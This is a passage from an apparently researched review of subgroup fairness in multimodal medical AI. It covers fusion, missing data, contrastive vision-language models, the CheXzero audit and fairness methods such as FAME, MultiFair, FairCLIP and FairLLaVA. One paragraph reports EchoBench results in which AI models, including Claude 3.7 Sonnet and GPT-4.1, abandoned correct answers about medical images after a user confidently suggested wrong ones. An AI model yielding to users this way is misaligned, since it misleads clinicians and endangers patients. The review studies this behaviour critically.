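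Late fusion also misses evidence that exists only in the combination of two inputs. *DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which two measurements tend to rise and fall together in ill patients and to move in opposite directions in healthy ones. Each measurement alone has the same distribution in ill and healthy patients, so each separate prediction is always 50%, and any late fusion of the two is wrong half the time. A model that uses both measurements together is wrong only about 20% of the time. If a disease produces this pattern mainly in one group, late fusion will miss more ill patients in that group.

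Early and intermediate fusion can learn such combinations, but they can also combine faint clues about who the patient is. If a scan and a record each predict a patient's insurance with an AUROC of 0.85, and the two clues are independent and follow bell curves, together they give an AUROC of about 0.93. In Jones and Glocker's experiment, wrong labels for one group did significant damage when the AUROC for identifying the group was above 0.9. Fusion could therefore let a model learn a separate, wrong rule for a group that neither modality identifies well enough alone. If the labels are correct, the same ability can help. For example, a model that recognises patients with darker skin can learn to discount their oximeter readings.

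Early fusion also risks overfitting because it gives the model a very large number of inputs at once. Overfitting probably affects small groups most.

No type of fusion protects against a shortcut that both modalities support. Zhu and colleagues describe an Alzheimer's study that enrols older people with the disease and younger people without it. Brain scans and memory test results both change with age even in healthy people, so a model can use either one to detect age instead of disease, and their agreement looks like strong evidence. In a simplified calculation, a rule based only on a background trait such as age was wrong for 10% of people in the original study and for 90% in a study with the opposite enrolment pattern.

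Fusion can also coincide with smaller gaps between subgroups. *FAST-CAD* (2025) describes a system that diagnoses stroke from a patient's face, tongue, body movements and speech. The best single-modality model's AUROC differed by 0.083 between the best-served and worst-served subgroups. A model that joined the features of all modalities reduced the difference to 0.056 and raised the AUROC of the worst-served subgroup from 0.764 to 0.830. The two models appear to use different encoders, so fusion may not account for the whole improvement.

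### When one modality dominates training

When developers train several encoders together, each encoder learns from the error of the combined prediction. Suppose a simple model adds up the evidence from each modality and initially gives an ill patient a risk of 50%, an error of 0.5. If the record encoder learns quickly and raises the prediction to 90%, the error falls to 0.1. The correction that reaches the scan encoder is then a fifth as large, even if that encoder has learned almost nothing.

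*Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) calls this the greedy learner hypothesis and supports it with experiments on several datasets. *Modality Competition* (2022) proves that, in the networks it analyses, the random settings at the start of training can determine which modality dominates, while the network barely learns the others. Strict late fusion avoids this competition because each model trains separately. But according to *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* (2023), joint training need not produce a dominant modality either.

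Dominance by one modality can harm a group because training reduces the average error. Suppose the training data include 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B. Predictions from the record alone are correct for 90% of group A and 70% of group B, while predictions from the scan alone are correct for 85% of both. Overall, the record gives 88% accuracy and the scan 85%, so a model that learns mainly from one modality will probably rely on the record, even though the scan is more accurate for group B.

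The modalities in medical models often differ in how well they predict outcomes. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) reports that a standard fusion model reached an AUROC of 0.760 with the health record alone, 0.615 with the chest X-ray alone and 0.819 with both. The X-ray was a weak predictor by itself but improved prediction a lot when combined with the record, so a model that neglected it would have lost useful information.

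Developers can counteract one modality's dominance by increasing the training step size for the slower encoder. This may not be enough, because learning from only one modality early in training can leave a lasting bias, according to *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026).

### Why scans and tests are missing

Most patients do not have every modality. In the hospital data behind *MoE-Health* (2025), only 37.4% of admissions had all of them. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities*, list cost, technical failures and patients who drop out among the reasons. They also set out the standard distinction between three kinds of missing data:

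- Data are missing completely at random if their absence has nothing to do with the patient, as when a scanner breaks down.
- Data are missing at random if their absence depends only on recorded information, as when doctors order a scan according to age.
- Data are missing not at random if their absence depends on what they would have shown. Brain scans, for example, are often missing for people with advanced dementia because studies restrict who can enrol.

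The same team looked at which of six types of data, such as laboratory values and notes, each patient in MIMIC-IV had, and found 47 different patterns. For about 29% of the patients who survived, the pattern alone made the outcome highly predictable. The team did not measure whether the patterns differed by race or income.

A model can learn from patterns in missing data, which can harm a group whose data are missing for a different reason. Suppose 1,300 patients have no scan. In group A, doctors skipped the scan for 900 patients who seemed well, and 5% of them are ill. In group B, 400 patients had no access to a scanner, and 15% of them are ill. If the model can't tell the groups apart, it will estimate an 8% risk for every patient without a scan, about half the true risk in group B.

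When a patient is missing one kind of data, a late-fusion model can use the predictions it has from the other kinds. Early fusion needs complete data, so developers must fill in the missing values or exclude the patient. If scans exist for 90% of group A and 60% of group B, excluding patients without scans turns two groups of 1,000 into groups of 900 and 600.

A model's accuracy also varies with the data available for each patient. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (2025) describes a model that predicts readmission in MIMIC-IV. Its AUROC was highest for patients with every modality and ranged from 0.665 to 0.820 in the larger groups with incomplete data. AUROC did not rise steadily with the number of modalities, perhaps because the groups also differed in other ways.

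### Equal treatment with unequal access

Unequal access can create a gap even if a model treats patients with the same inputs alike. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 90% when it has a scan and a record but 70% when it has only the record, and that each group contains 1,000 ill patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with a scan | 900 | 600 |
| Flagged, with a scan | 810 | 540 |
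| Ill patients without a scan | 100 | 400 |
| Flagged, without a scan | 70 | 280 |
| Overall sensitivity | 88% | 82% |

An audit of only patients with scans would find no gap, and neither would an audit of only patients without them. Across all ill patients, however, the model misses 120 in group A and 180 in group B. This six-point gap in sensitivity is the 30-percentage-point difference in access to scans multiplied by the 20-point loss of sensitivity without a scan.

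The unequal access is a failure of the health system, or of whoever decides which patients get scans. The model's design is also at fault if the 20-point loss is avoidable. Suppose a separate model trained only on records could find 80% of ill patients. If the hospital used it for everyone without a scan, sensitivity would rise to 89% in group A and 86% in group B. Half of the original gap would then be due to poor design and half to access. If no model could find more than 70% from the record, a better design would not help. Joint training can leave the record encoder undertrained, so both causes probably contribute in practice.

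Removing the scan from the model would close the gap, but only by lowering sensitivity to 70% in both groups. Compared with a model that uses only records, the multimodal model finds 180 more ill patients in group A and 120 more in group B. The hospital could also lower the threshold for patients without scans, which would identify more of the ill patients in group B but also give that group most of the additional false alarms.

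### Experiments that add and remove modalities

Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Multimodal Paradox*, used two datasets of emergency patients, both derived from MIMIC, to test the effect of adding modalities. The model predicted hospital admission in the first dataset and the need for intensive care within 24 hours in the second. The team converted every input, including X-rays and electrocardiograms, into text and joined the texts' embeddings.

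Accuracy rose in both datasets as Sampath and colleagues added more kinds of data. In the first dataset, the gap in selection rates between White and non-White patients widened. Sensitivity fell at first, then improved when they added diagnosis codes and details of the patient's arrival. In the second dataset, a model that used only vital signs had a sensitivity of 69.4% for White patients and 56.5% for non-White patients. Selection rates and sensitivity both rose as they added data, which they interpreted as an improvement in fairness. But both groups' rates can rise while the gap between them stays the same or grows.

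Equal rates can also be misleading. Using X-rays alone, the hospital admission model flagged nearly everyone, so its sensitivity was almost 100% in both racial groups, but its AUROC was 0.51, about what chance would give.

To study missing data, the team hid modalities at random when testing the models. They report that accuracy and fairness both declined, even when only one or two less important modalities were missing. But random hiding removes data from every group at about the same rate, so the experiment does not represent a hospital where one group gets fewer scans.

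Yu and colleagues obtained a more reassuring result in their benchmark, which covered 73,181 intensive-care stays at the same Boston hospital.

| Modalities | AUROC for death in hospital | AUROC for a stay of more than three days |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics and vital signs | 0.878 | 0.841 |
| With X-rays | 0.880 | 0.843 |
| With radiology reports | 0.894 | 0.853 |
| With both | 0.892 | 0.850 |

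The table shows the best result for each combination. To measure fairness, the team divided the lowest group's selection rate by the highest group's, so rates of 8% and 10% would give 0.8. They did the same for sensitivity and the false positive rate. These ratios remained stable as they added modalities, but existing gaps remained. AUROC was lower for older patients in both tasks, for Hispanic patients in predictions of death and for Asian patients in predictions of a long stay.

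Because both teams used data from the same hospital, their results probably differ because of how they designed their experiments. Sampath and colleagues started with an X-ray or an electrocardiogram that predicted little, so each new modality could change many predictions. Yu and colleagues started with a strong model, and the added modalities raised its AUROC by less than 0.02, so the gaps had less room to change. Missing images probably limited the effect further, since X-rays contributed much more among patients who had every modality.

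The outcomes also differ. Staff may make different admission decisions for similar patients, so a model that predicts admission more accurately may also reproduce unequal decisions. Death in hospital depends less directly on staff decisions. Finally, Yu and colleagues compared groups with ratios, whereas Sampath and colleagues judged fairness partly by whether the rates rose.

### FAME: weighting modalities by fairness

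*Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME*, by Hooman, Wu and colleagues (2025), presents a method that gives more weight to modalities with more equal error rates. The team applied it to demographic data, structured clinical data and notes from 33,721 patients in an earlier release of MIMIC. It works as follows:

1. Attach a small classifier to each modality's embedding and measure its error rate for each group.
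2. Subtract the overall error rate from each group's error rate, and divide by the overall error rate or by one minus that rate, whichever is larger. If the overall error rate is 20% and two groups have rates of 16% and 28%, the results are −0.05 and 0.10.
3. Square the results, add them, take the square root and divide by the number of groups. This gives 0.056. Squaring prevents positive and negative differences from cancelling out.
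4. Average this figure, the error distribution disparity index (EDDI), over ethnicity, age and insurance.
5. Increase each modality's weight in proportion to how far its EDDI is below that of the least fair modality, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the three modalities start with equal weights and have EDDIs of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.04. With an update rate of 1, one round changes the weights to 0.31, 0.35 and 0.33. FAME also learns a separate weight for each number in the embeddings and adds the fused model's EDDI to the training loss.

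| Prediction | Plain average of modalities | Fairness weights without the weights for individual numbers | Full FAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | AUROC 0.93, EDDI 1.39% | AUROC 0.92, EDDI 1.66% | AUROC 0.94, EDDI 0.44% |
| Long stay | AUROC 0.96, EDDI 0.34% | AUROC 1.00, EDDI 0.07% | AUROC 1.00, EDDI 0.02% |
| Mechanical ventilation | AUROC 0.83, EDDI 3.11% | AUROC 0.88, EDDI 4.96% | AUROC 0.84, EDDI 2.77% |

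The full method had the lowest EDDI of these three versions in every task. But without the weights for individual numbers, the fairness weights did worse than a plain average in two of the three tasks, so they may not be responsible for the improvement, even though they are the method's main idea. One likely reason is that the small classifiers are never trained, so their errors come from random settings and may be a poor measure of how fair a modality is. For ventilation, leaving out demographic data gave a lower EDDI than FAME (1.29%), but it also lowered the AUROC to 0.78.

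The perfect AUROC for predicting a long stay is suspicious because the inputs could reveal the answer, for instance through notes written late in the stay. EDDI counts missed patients and false alarms as the same kind of error, so two groups can have equal error rates even if the model misses far more ill patients in one of them. Hooman and colleagues did not test the method on images or on data from another hospital.

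### MultiFair: adjusting the training steps

*MultiFair*, by Zubair, Zheng and colleagues (2025), addresses modality dominance and group gaps together by adjusting how much it updates each encoder in a training step, based on two factors.

The first factor slows modalities that are learning quickly. It equals 1.2 times the other modalities' share of the recent change in AUROC. If AUROC has just risen by 0.03 for one type of eye scan and by 0.01 for another, this factor shrinks the first encoder's step to 30% of its usual size and the second's to 90%.

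The second factor applies only when the gap between the highest and lowest group AUROCs reaches a set limit, such as 0.04. Each group gets a value that is above 1 if its AUROC is below the group average and below 1 if its AUROC is higher. The method averages these values, weighted by each group's share of the current batch of patients, and multiplies the encoder's whole step by the result. Two penalties in the loss also push the encoders to learn in compatible directions and reduce AUROC differences between groups.

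The second factor can work against its purpose. Suppose group A makes up 85% of a batch and has an AUROC of 0.88, while group B makes up 15% and has an AUROC of 0.80. With the settings the team used for sex in one dataset, the groups' values are 0.6 and 1.4, which average 0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 1.4 = 0.72 across the batch. The encoder therefore learns more slowly when the smaller group has the lower AUROC. The step is the same for all patients in the batch, so only the penalty on unequal AUROCs directly favours a smaller gap.

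Zubair and colleagues tested the method on two glaucoma datasets and on chest X-rays. The first glaucoma dataset contains two types of eye image from 10,000 patients. The most informative comparison on this dataset is with CGGM, a method that balances modalities without considering groups.

| | CGGM | MultiFair |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, men | 0.873 | 0.881 |
| AUROC, women | 0.839 | 0.844 |
| Sensitivity at a 10% false positive rate, men | 69% | 68% |
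| Sensitivity at a 10% false positive rate, women | 62% | 65% |

MultiFair had a slightly higher AUROC than CGGM for both sexes but did not narrow the AUROC gap between them. The gap in sensitivity was roughly half as large, although the confidence intervals overlap (2 to 6 points for MultiFair and 2 to 11 for CGGM). At a fixed threshold of 0.5, a combined measure of differences in error rates between racial groups was about 15 points with MultiFair and 7 with FairVision, an earlier fairness method with a lower AUROC (0.80, compared with 0.86). MultiFair is trained to equalize AUROCs rather than error rates, which is a limitation for a clinic that uses one threshold.

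Correcting modality dominance alone did not make the model fair. Without the group adjustment, overall AUROC remained high but men and women differed by 6 to 7 points. Removing the modality adjustment instead gave the two sexes similar AUROCs of about 0.77, well below the full method's.

Training with MultiFair took about 31 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 4 to 11 for simple fusion models, but the finished model is no slower to use. A larger practical drawback is that each attribute needs its own model. A hospital concerned about fairness by both sex and race would need two models, which could give different results for the same patient.

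Neither FAME nor MultiFair would solve unequal access to scans. In the FAME study, Hooman and colleagues kept only patients with both structured data and notes, and MultiFair measures group gaps only among patients with all modalities. In the example with 90% and 70% sensitivity, the gap is zero among patients with scans, so neither method would have a gap to correct. If FAME included patients without scans, shifting weight from the scan to the record could narrow the gap by missing more ill patients who have scans.

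## Models trained on images and text together

The models discussed so far mostly learned from labels such as "pneumonia" or "died in hospital". A vision-language model can instead learn from X-rays and radiologists' reports on them, so nobody has to label the diseases. It can still pick up bias from what doctors wrote and from which patients they happened to see.

### Contrastive training

Many medical vision-language models build on CLIP, a general model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. The training objective is to make each image's embedding similar to that of its own text and dissimilar to those of all other texts in the same small batch (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Fairness Vision-Language Learning for Medical Image Analysis*).

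For a batch of N pairs, let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between X-ray i and report j, divided by a constant called the temperature. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

L = −(1/2N) × Σᵢ [ln(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)) + ln(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ))]

The first fraction is the probability that the model picks the right report for X-ray i, and the second is the probability that it picks the right X-ray for report i. The batch below has three patients, two with pneumonia. Each cell gives the similarity and, in brackets, the rounded probability that the model picks that report for that X-ray.

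| | Report 1 (pneumonia) | Report 2 (pneumonia) | Report 3 (broken rib) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray 1 | 3 (71%) | 2 (26%) | 0 (4%) |
| X-ray 2 | 2 (26%) | 3 (71%) | 0 (4%) |
| X-ray 3 | 0 (5%) | 0 (5%) | 3 (91%) |

Picking the X-ray that matches each report gives the same probabilities here. The loss is −ln(0.71), or 0.35, for each pneumonia patient and 0.10 for the patient with the broken rib, so the average loss is 0.26.

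### False mismatches

Report 2 describes X-ray 1 fairly well, since both patients have pneumonia, but the loss treats the two as a mismatch. Training pushes each mismatched pair apart in proportion to the probability the model assigns it, so it pushes X-ray 1 away from Report 2 about seven times as hard as from the report on the broken rib.

To reduce the loss further, the model has to find something that distinguishes the two pneumonia patients. This could be a medically useful detail, such as which lung is affected. It could also be the patient's age or sex, if the reports contain clues to them. This may be one reason these models encode demographic information.

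Mehda and colleagues argue that false mismatches harm minority patients most because of the inadequate summaries mentioned earlier. Developers have to shorten notes for CLIP because it can process at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words). But for this claim about harm, Mehda and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues, who discuss errors in summaries without comparing them between patient groups. Poor summaries also cause a different problem, since they pair an image with the wrong text, whereas false mismatches occur even when every report is perfect.

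Contrastive training does not by itself single out small groups. If 10% of patients have pneumonia and developers fill batches of 32 at random, each pneumonia patient averages about three false mismatches, regardless of group. The harm could still be unequal if the texts differ between groups. For example, Mehda and colleagues describe evidence that training mostly on English can place Spanish reports far from English reports with the same clinical meaning. The claim about minority patients is therefore plausible but untested, and researchers could test it by counting summary errors in each group.

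### The certainty gap

After contrastive training, a model can check an X-ray for a disease that nobody labeled, a method called zero-shot classification. It compares the X-ray with two sentences, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and converts the two similarities into a probability.

Two groups can have the same accuracy even if the model's confidence is much lower for one of them. Suppose each group has ten ill patients and the threshold is 50%. In group A, the model gives eight patients a probability of 90% and two a probability of 10%. In group B, it gives eight patients 55% and two 45%. Sensitivity is 80% in both groups. If a new scanner then lowers every probability by 10 percentage points, sensitivity stays at 80% in group A but drops to zero in group B.

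In *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*, Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025) define a patient's certainty score as the probability that the model gives to the correct diagnosis. The certainty gap is the largest difference in average score between any two groups. They also count the predictions between 40% and 60%, which a small change in the image could reverse.

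CLIP was tested on Harvard-FairVLMed, the collection of eye images and notes for glaucoma, before it was trained on such images. Among White men over 60, 33% of its predictions fell in the uncertain range, compared with 63% among White women under 60. Sensitivity was similar in the two groups, at 86% and 80% respectively.

However, fewer uncertain predictions do not always mean better care. After the team trained the model on the eye data, only 4% of predictions for the younger White women were uncertain, but sensitivity in this group fell from 80% to 17%. The model now predicted with high confidence that most of these women were healthy. The certainty gap is therefore most useful alongside error rates.

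Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, CMAC-MMD. It measures the margin by which the model prefers the correct diagnosis to the best alternative, and penalises differences in this margin between groups. It compares the whole distribution of margins, so it can detect differences that comparing averages would miss. On skin images, the largest gap in sensitivity between groups defined by age and sex fell from 50 to 26 percentage points, while AUROC rose from 0.94 to 0.97.

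The team's counts of missed cancers imply a smaller improvement, from about 28 to 20 points. Some groups were also very small. Among women under 40, the model missed 5 of 13 cancers with ordinary training and 2 with CMAC-MMD, so a large change in sensitivity depends on three patients. Across all groups, missed cancers fell from 64 to 46 of 379. The evidence that CMAC-MMD improves detection is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes detection more equal.

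### The CheXzero study

Yang and colleagues published the most detailed audit of a medical vision-language model in March 2025. They examined CheXzero, which starts from CLIP and learns from MIMIC's X-rays and reports without disease labels. They tested it on about 859,000 X-rays from the MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH, PadChest (Alicante, Spain) and VinDr (Hanoi, Vietnam) collections. Radiologists or other trained physicians had labeled about 45,000 of the images, and software had extracted labels for many of the others from reports.

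In MIMIC, the model more often labeled ill patients "no finding" if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40. This underdiagnosis was even more common in some combined groups, such as Black women. Among women, the underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. A second vision-language model, KAD, gave similar results.

The team also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. The model matched or exceeded the radiologists' accuracy on three findings, with AUROCs of 0.92 for an enlarged central chest region, 0.94 for fluid around the lungs and 0.92 for lung opacity. But how often it missed disease varied more between patient groups than the radiologists' average did, whether patients were grouped by sex, age, race, or race and sex combined.

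Yang and colleagues report extremely small p-values for the enlarged central chest region. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. The team used a rank test, which checks whether one set of values tends to be higher than another. Comparing the model's one gap with the radiologists' three could not give a p-value below 0.25. The test probably compared gaps from the 1,000 resamples of the images that the team used to estimate uncertainty, although the paper does not specify this.

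If so, the p-values mainly reflect the number of resamples, which a computer can increase without adding a single patient. Working backwards from a test of 1,000 resampled gaps for the model against 1,000 for the radiologists gives these approximate results:

| Groups compared | Reported p-value | Implied share of comparisons in which the model's gap is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³¹ | 81% |
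| Over 80 and 18 to 40 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰³ | 78% |
| White and Black patients | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹³ | 76% |
| White men and Black women | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰⁶ | 90% |

A more conventional analysis would give nonsignificant p-values of roughly 0.10 to 0.24. This calculation is rough because it treats the model's and the radiologists' resamples as independent, even though both read the same images. The model may well have larger gaps than radiologists, but these p-values are not strong evidence for it. The groups were also small. If the test images resembled the rest of CheXpert, only about 36 of the 666 came from Black patients, and even fewer from Black women with the finding.

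The comparison also depends on thresholds. Suppose the model and the radiologists both score one group 0.3 standard deviations lower. If the radiologists miss 5% of ill patients in the better-served group, they will miss about 9% in the other. If the model uses a stricter threshold and misses 20% in the better-served group, it will miss about 29% in the other. The gap is 4 points for the radiologists and 9 for the model, although the difference in scores is the same.

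Thresholds and disease prevalence probably also explain part of the gaps in MIMIC. The team used the same threshold for everyone. Groups with more missed illness had fewer false alarms, and disease prevalence differed significantly between groups.

The team used PadChest to test many more findings, selecting 48 that each had more than 100 images and an AUROC of at least 0.7. The rate of missed cases differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of them. The largest gap, 24 points, was for multiple nodules.

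Small samples could produce many gaps of this size. If a finding has 50 images from each sex and the model's true miss rate is 30% for both, chance alone will produce a gap of more than 5 points about 58% of the time. With 500 images from each sex, that falls to 8%. The count of 31 is hard to interpret without the number of images for each finding. The confidence interval for multiple nodules, 22.5 to 26.0 points, also seems too narrow. That finding had 102 images, so with equal numbers of women and men the interval should be at least 23 points wide.

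The evidence for age gaps is stronger. For 45 of the 48 findings, the share of missed cases differed by more than 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Chance is unlikely to explain so many large gaps, though thresholds may explain some of them. The largest gap, 100 points for a breathing tube in the neck, came from a finding with only 163 images across all ages.

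CheXzero also encodes demographic information. On 480 MIMIC images, balanced by age, sex and race, a linear probe identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, women with 0.92 and patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94. Three radiologists did fairly well on sex, worse on age and only slightly better than chance on race. However, the probe had learned from labeled examples, while the radiologists had no training for the task. Encoding race does not prove that CheXzero, or any other model, uses race to make a diagnosis.

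Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero, which was trained on reports instead of disease labels, with an ordinary supervised network of similar accuracy, and neither was consistently fairer. CheXzero had smaller fairness gaps on unseen MIMIC images, but the supervised network generally had smaller gaps at other hospitals.

### What fine-tuning changes

Hospitals and developers often fine-tune a general model, meaning they train it further on their own task. Mehda and colleagues describe an audit by Sun and colleagues of four CLIP-based models on NIH X-rays. Retraining either the whole model or only a final layer raised accuracy, but the gaps between groups stayed the same or widened. Mehda and colleagues call the idea that fine-tuning cannot remove this bias a strong hypothesis rather than an established finding, because the evidence comes from a few models and an early report.

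Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with eight models on skin images. Fine-tuning raised AUROC by 0.20 to 0.43, but the largest gap in sensitivity between groups widened in seven of the eight models, by as much as 29 percentage points.

Fine-tuning can widen a gap without harming anyone. A model that flags nearly everyone, like the hospital admission model described earlier, has almost no gap in sensitivity, but a gap can appear once it starts to distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. Fine-tuning also teaches a model how common the disease is in each group, which can widen gaps at a shared threshold. In the skin data, 6% of images from women under 40 showed cancer, compared with 38% of those from men over 60.

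However, Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, found weak evidence that fine-tuning on eye images reduced some of CLIP's gaps. CMAC-MMD is also a form of fine-tuning, so its results count against the view that developers must remove bias during the original training. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that ordinary fine-tuning can make a model more accurate without making it fairer.

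### When text outweighs the image

Some vision-language models read a question or a clinical note along with the image, and the text can override what the image shows. Mehda and colleagues describe EchoBench, a test in which a user confidently suggests a wrong answer about a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer in 46% of these trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. LLaVA-Med, a specialised medical model, failed more than 95% of the time, although some of its failures came from an inability to follow instructions. Newer models are much stronger, so current rates may differ.

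If text can outweigh an image, words that identify a patient's group can change the diagnosis. Suppose an X-ray alone gives a 75% probability of pneumonia, or odds of 3 to 1. The note contains a phrase that was more common among healthy patients in the training data, so the model divides the odds by four. The probability falls to 43%, and the model no longer flags the patient if the threshold is 50%. It would still flag another patient with the same X-ray whose note lacked that phrase.

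A note can suggest a patient's group without naming it. A request for an interpreter suggests a patient's language, and a mention of Medicaid suggests a low income. Words such as "noncompliant" appear more often in notes about Black patients. Deleting race from a note would leave all these clues in place. An auditor can check whether such clues affect a model's output by changing a patient's description while keeping the image the same.

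Naming a patient's demographic group can also reduce gaps between groups. Yang and colleagues added demographic details to CheXzero's test sentences, for example "The female patient has pneumonia". This narrowed gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia, so the effect may depend on the diagnosis, even within the same model.

### Systems that call tools

Newer systems can combine several models to answer a question about an X-ray. In MedRAX, a language model selects a tool, reads the result and then calls another tool or answers. The tools include a disease classifier, a report generator and a segmentation tool, which outlines parts of the image. If the final answers are worse for one group, the cause could be a tool that works worse for that group, the language model's choice of tools or how it uses their results.

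Xu, Jin and Li (2026), in *DUCX*, present an audit that measures these possible causes separately:

1. For tool access, take the questions for which the driver used a given tool, and compare accuracy between groups.
2. For tool choice, compare how often the driver moves from one tool to another, such as from the classifier to the report generator.
3. For final reasoning, compare the quality of the written answers, as rated by another language model, and count cautious words such as "possibly" and explicit mentions of age or sex.

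The team tested five drivers on 2,500 questions from an existing benchmark and 2,000 new questions about 400 MIMIC studies. Each question had six possible answers. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 69%, and gaps by sex or age were mostly 2 to 4 percentage points.

These overall gaps are close to what chance would produce. With 2,500 questions split evenly between two groups and half of them answered correctly, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1.6 points. The expected gap is larger if answers about the same patient tend to be right or wrong together. The largest difference in equalised odds, 21 points by age, is hard to interpret because the answers are multiple-choice options whose meaning changes with each question.

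The gaps for individual tools were larger. When the driver used the segmentation tool, accuracy differed between groups by as much as 50 points, whereas the gaps for the classifier were close to zero on the existing benchmark. On the MIMIC questions, the largest gaps occurred with a tool for displaying images. But a tool's effect on the overall gap depends on how often the driver uses it. If a tool has a gap of 50 points but the driver uses it for 2% of questions in each group, it contributes one point to the overall gap. The gaps for rarely used tools are also less certain.

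The driver's choice of tools differed more by sex than by age. On the MIMIC questions, drivers more often returned to the classifier after displaying an image when the patient was a man. On the existing benchmark, one driver, Qwen3VL, averaged about five more cautious words per answer for one sex than for the other. The confidence interval ran from almost zero to 14 words, so a few unusual answers may explain much of this difference.

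DUCX can help developers decide where to look for the source of a gap, but it does not divide the final gap into parts that add up, because its three measures have different units. The driver may also call a tool mainly for difficult questions, so to find out whether the tool causes a gap, developers would need to replace or remove it and rerun the same questions. The audit did not cover race.

### FairCLIP

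FairCLIP changes contrastive training so that images and their own texts match about equally well in every group. It adds a penalty to CLIP's loss:

Total loss = CLIP loss + λ × Σ distance(scores in the whole batch, scores in one group)

The sum runs over the groups, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each score is the similarity between an image and its own text. The distance, called the Sinkhorn distance, is roughly how far one set of scores has to move to match the other. If one group's scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and another's are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, each score has to move by 0.2.

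This penalty does not directly target unequal diagnosis, so it could make images and notes match equally well in two groups while the model still missed more glaucoma in one.

In 2024, Luo and colleagues introduced FairCLIP and Harvard-FairVLMed, a dataset of 10,000 patients: 7,690 White, 1,491 Black and 819 Asian. Bansal and colleagues developed their own version, Robust FairCLIP, which gives less weight to batches with an unusually high or low loss, as these may contain faulty summaries. They compared it with the original FairCLIP and with a plain CLIP that had not been trained on the eye data. The table shows AUROC for detecting glaucoma.

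| Group | Plain CLIP | FairCLIP | Robust FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Black | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| White | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Hispanic | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Non-Hispanic | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

FairCLIP narrowed the race gap partly by lowering AUROC for Black patients. Robust FairCLIP improved AUROC for all three racial groups but widened the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients from 7 to 15 points. The Hispanic results are uncertain because only about 80 of the 2,000 test patients were Hispanic. Some of the improvement over plain CLIP may come from training on eye images rather than from the fairness penalty.

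To separate these effects, Bakker and colleagues compared FairCLIP with a CLIP model fine-tuned on the same data. They found that FairCLIP's published code calculated the similarities differently from how the paper described, and that it used the test set to choose the final model, which can make results look better than they are. They tested both the published code and a corrected version. The penalty brought the groups' similarity scores closer together, but neither version improved accuracy or fairness in detecting glaucoma.

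Zhang and colleagues also found no benefit from FairCLIP. With ordinary fine-tuning, AUROC was 0.71 and the largest gap in sensitivity between groups defined by age, sex and race was 41 percentage points. With FairCLIP applied to race, AUROC was 0.67 and the gap was 43 points. Applying it to each attribute in turn increased the gap to 66 points. Later methods have extended FairCLIP, but *FairEnc* (2026) notes that one of them, FairMoE, is not guaranteed to improve fairness.

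### FairLLaVA

Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, address models that write reports about images. Their method tries to remove demographic information from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes while processing the image and text. Each training step has two parts:

1. Train a small classifier to predict the patient's age group, sex and race from the hidden state.
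2. Keep that classifier fixed and adjust the report-writing model so that its hidden state helps the classifier less, while continuing to train it to write accurate reports.

The penalty compares the classifier's prediction from a patient's own hidden state with its prediction from other patients' states. Suppose the classifier gives a woman a 90% probability of being female from her own state and 50% from another patient's. Her penalty is ln(0.9) − ln(0.5), or 0.59. If her own state provides no extra information, the penalty is zero.

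The team compared FairLLaVA with LLaVA-Rad, a similar model without the penalty. RadGraph-F1 measures how well the findings and their locations match the radiologist's report, and GREEN uses a language model to judge clinically important errors. Both scores run from 0 to 100. Each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group scores on MIMIC images.

| | RadGraph-F1: LLaVA-Rad | RadGraph-F1: FairLLaVA | GREEN: LLaVA-Rad | GREEN: FairLLaVA |
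|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 29.8 | 28.5 | 35.8 | 34.3 |
| Race gap | 6.2 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Age gap | 20.0 | 5.6 | 16.9 | 12.3 |
| Sex gap | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

FairLLaVA narrowed five of the six gaps and slightly lowered overall quality, but the race gap in GREEN widened. When Bhosale and colleagues compared patients of the same sex and age group, this race gap fell from 6.3 to 4.8, so differences in age or sex may explain the increase. The race results are also uncertain because the team's breakdown of the test data includes only 77 samples from Asian patients and 51 from Hispanic patients. On PadChest the method changed little, and the age gap in GREEN fell only from 31.5 to 30.5.

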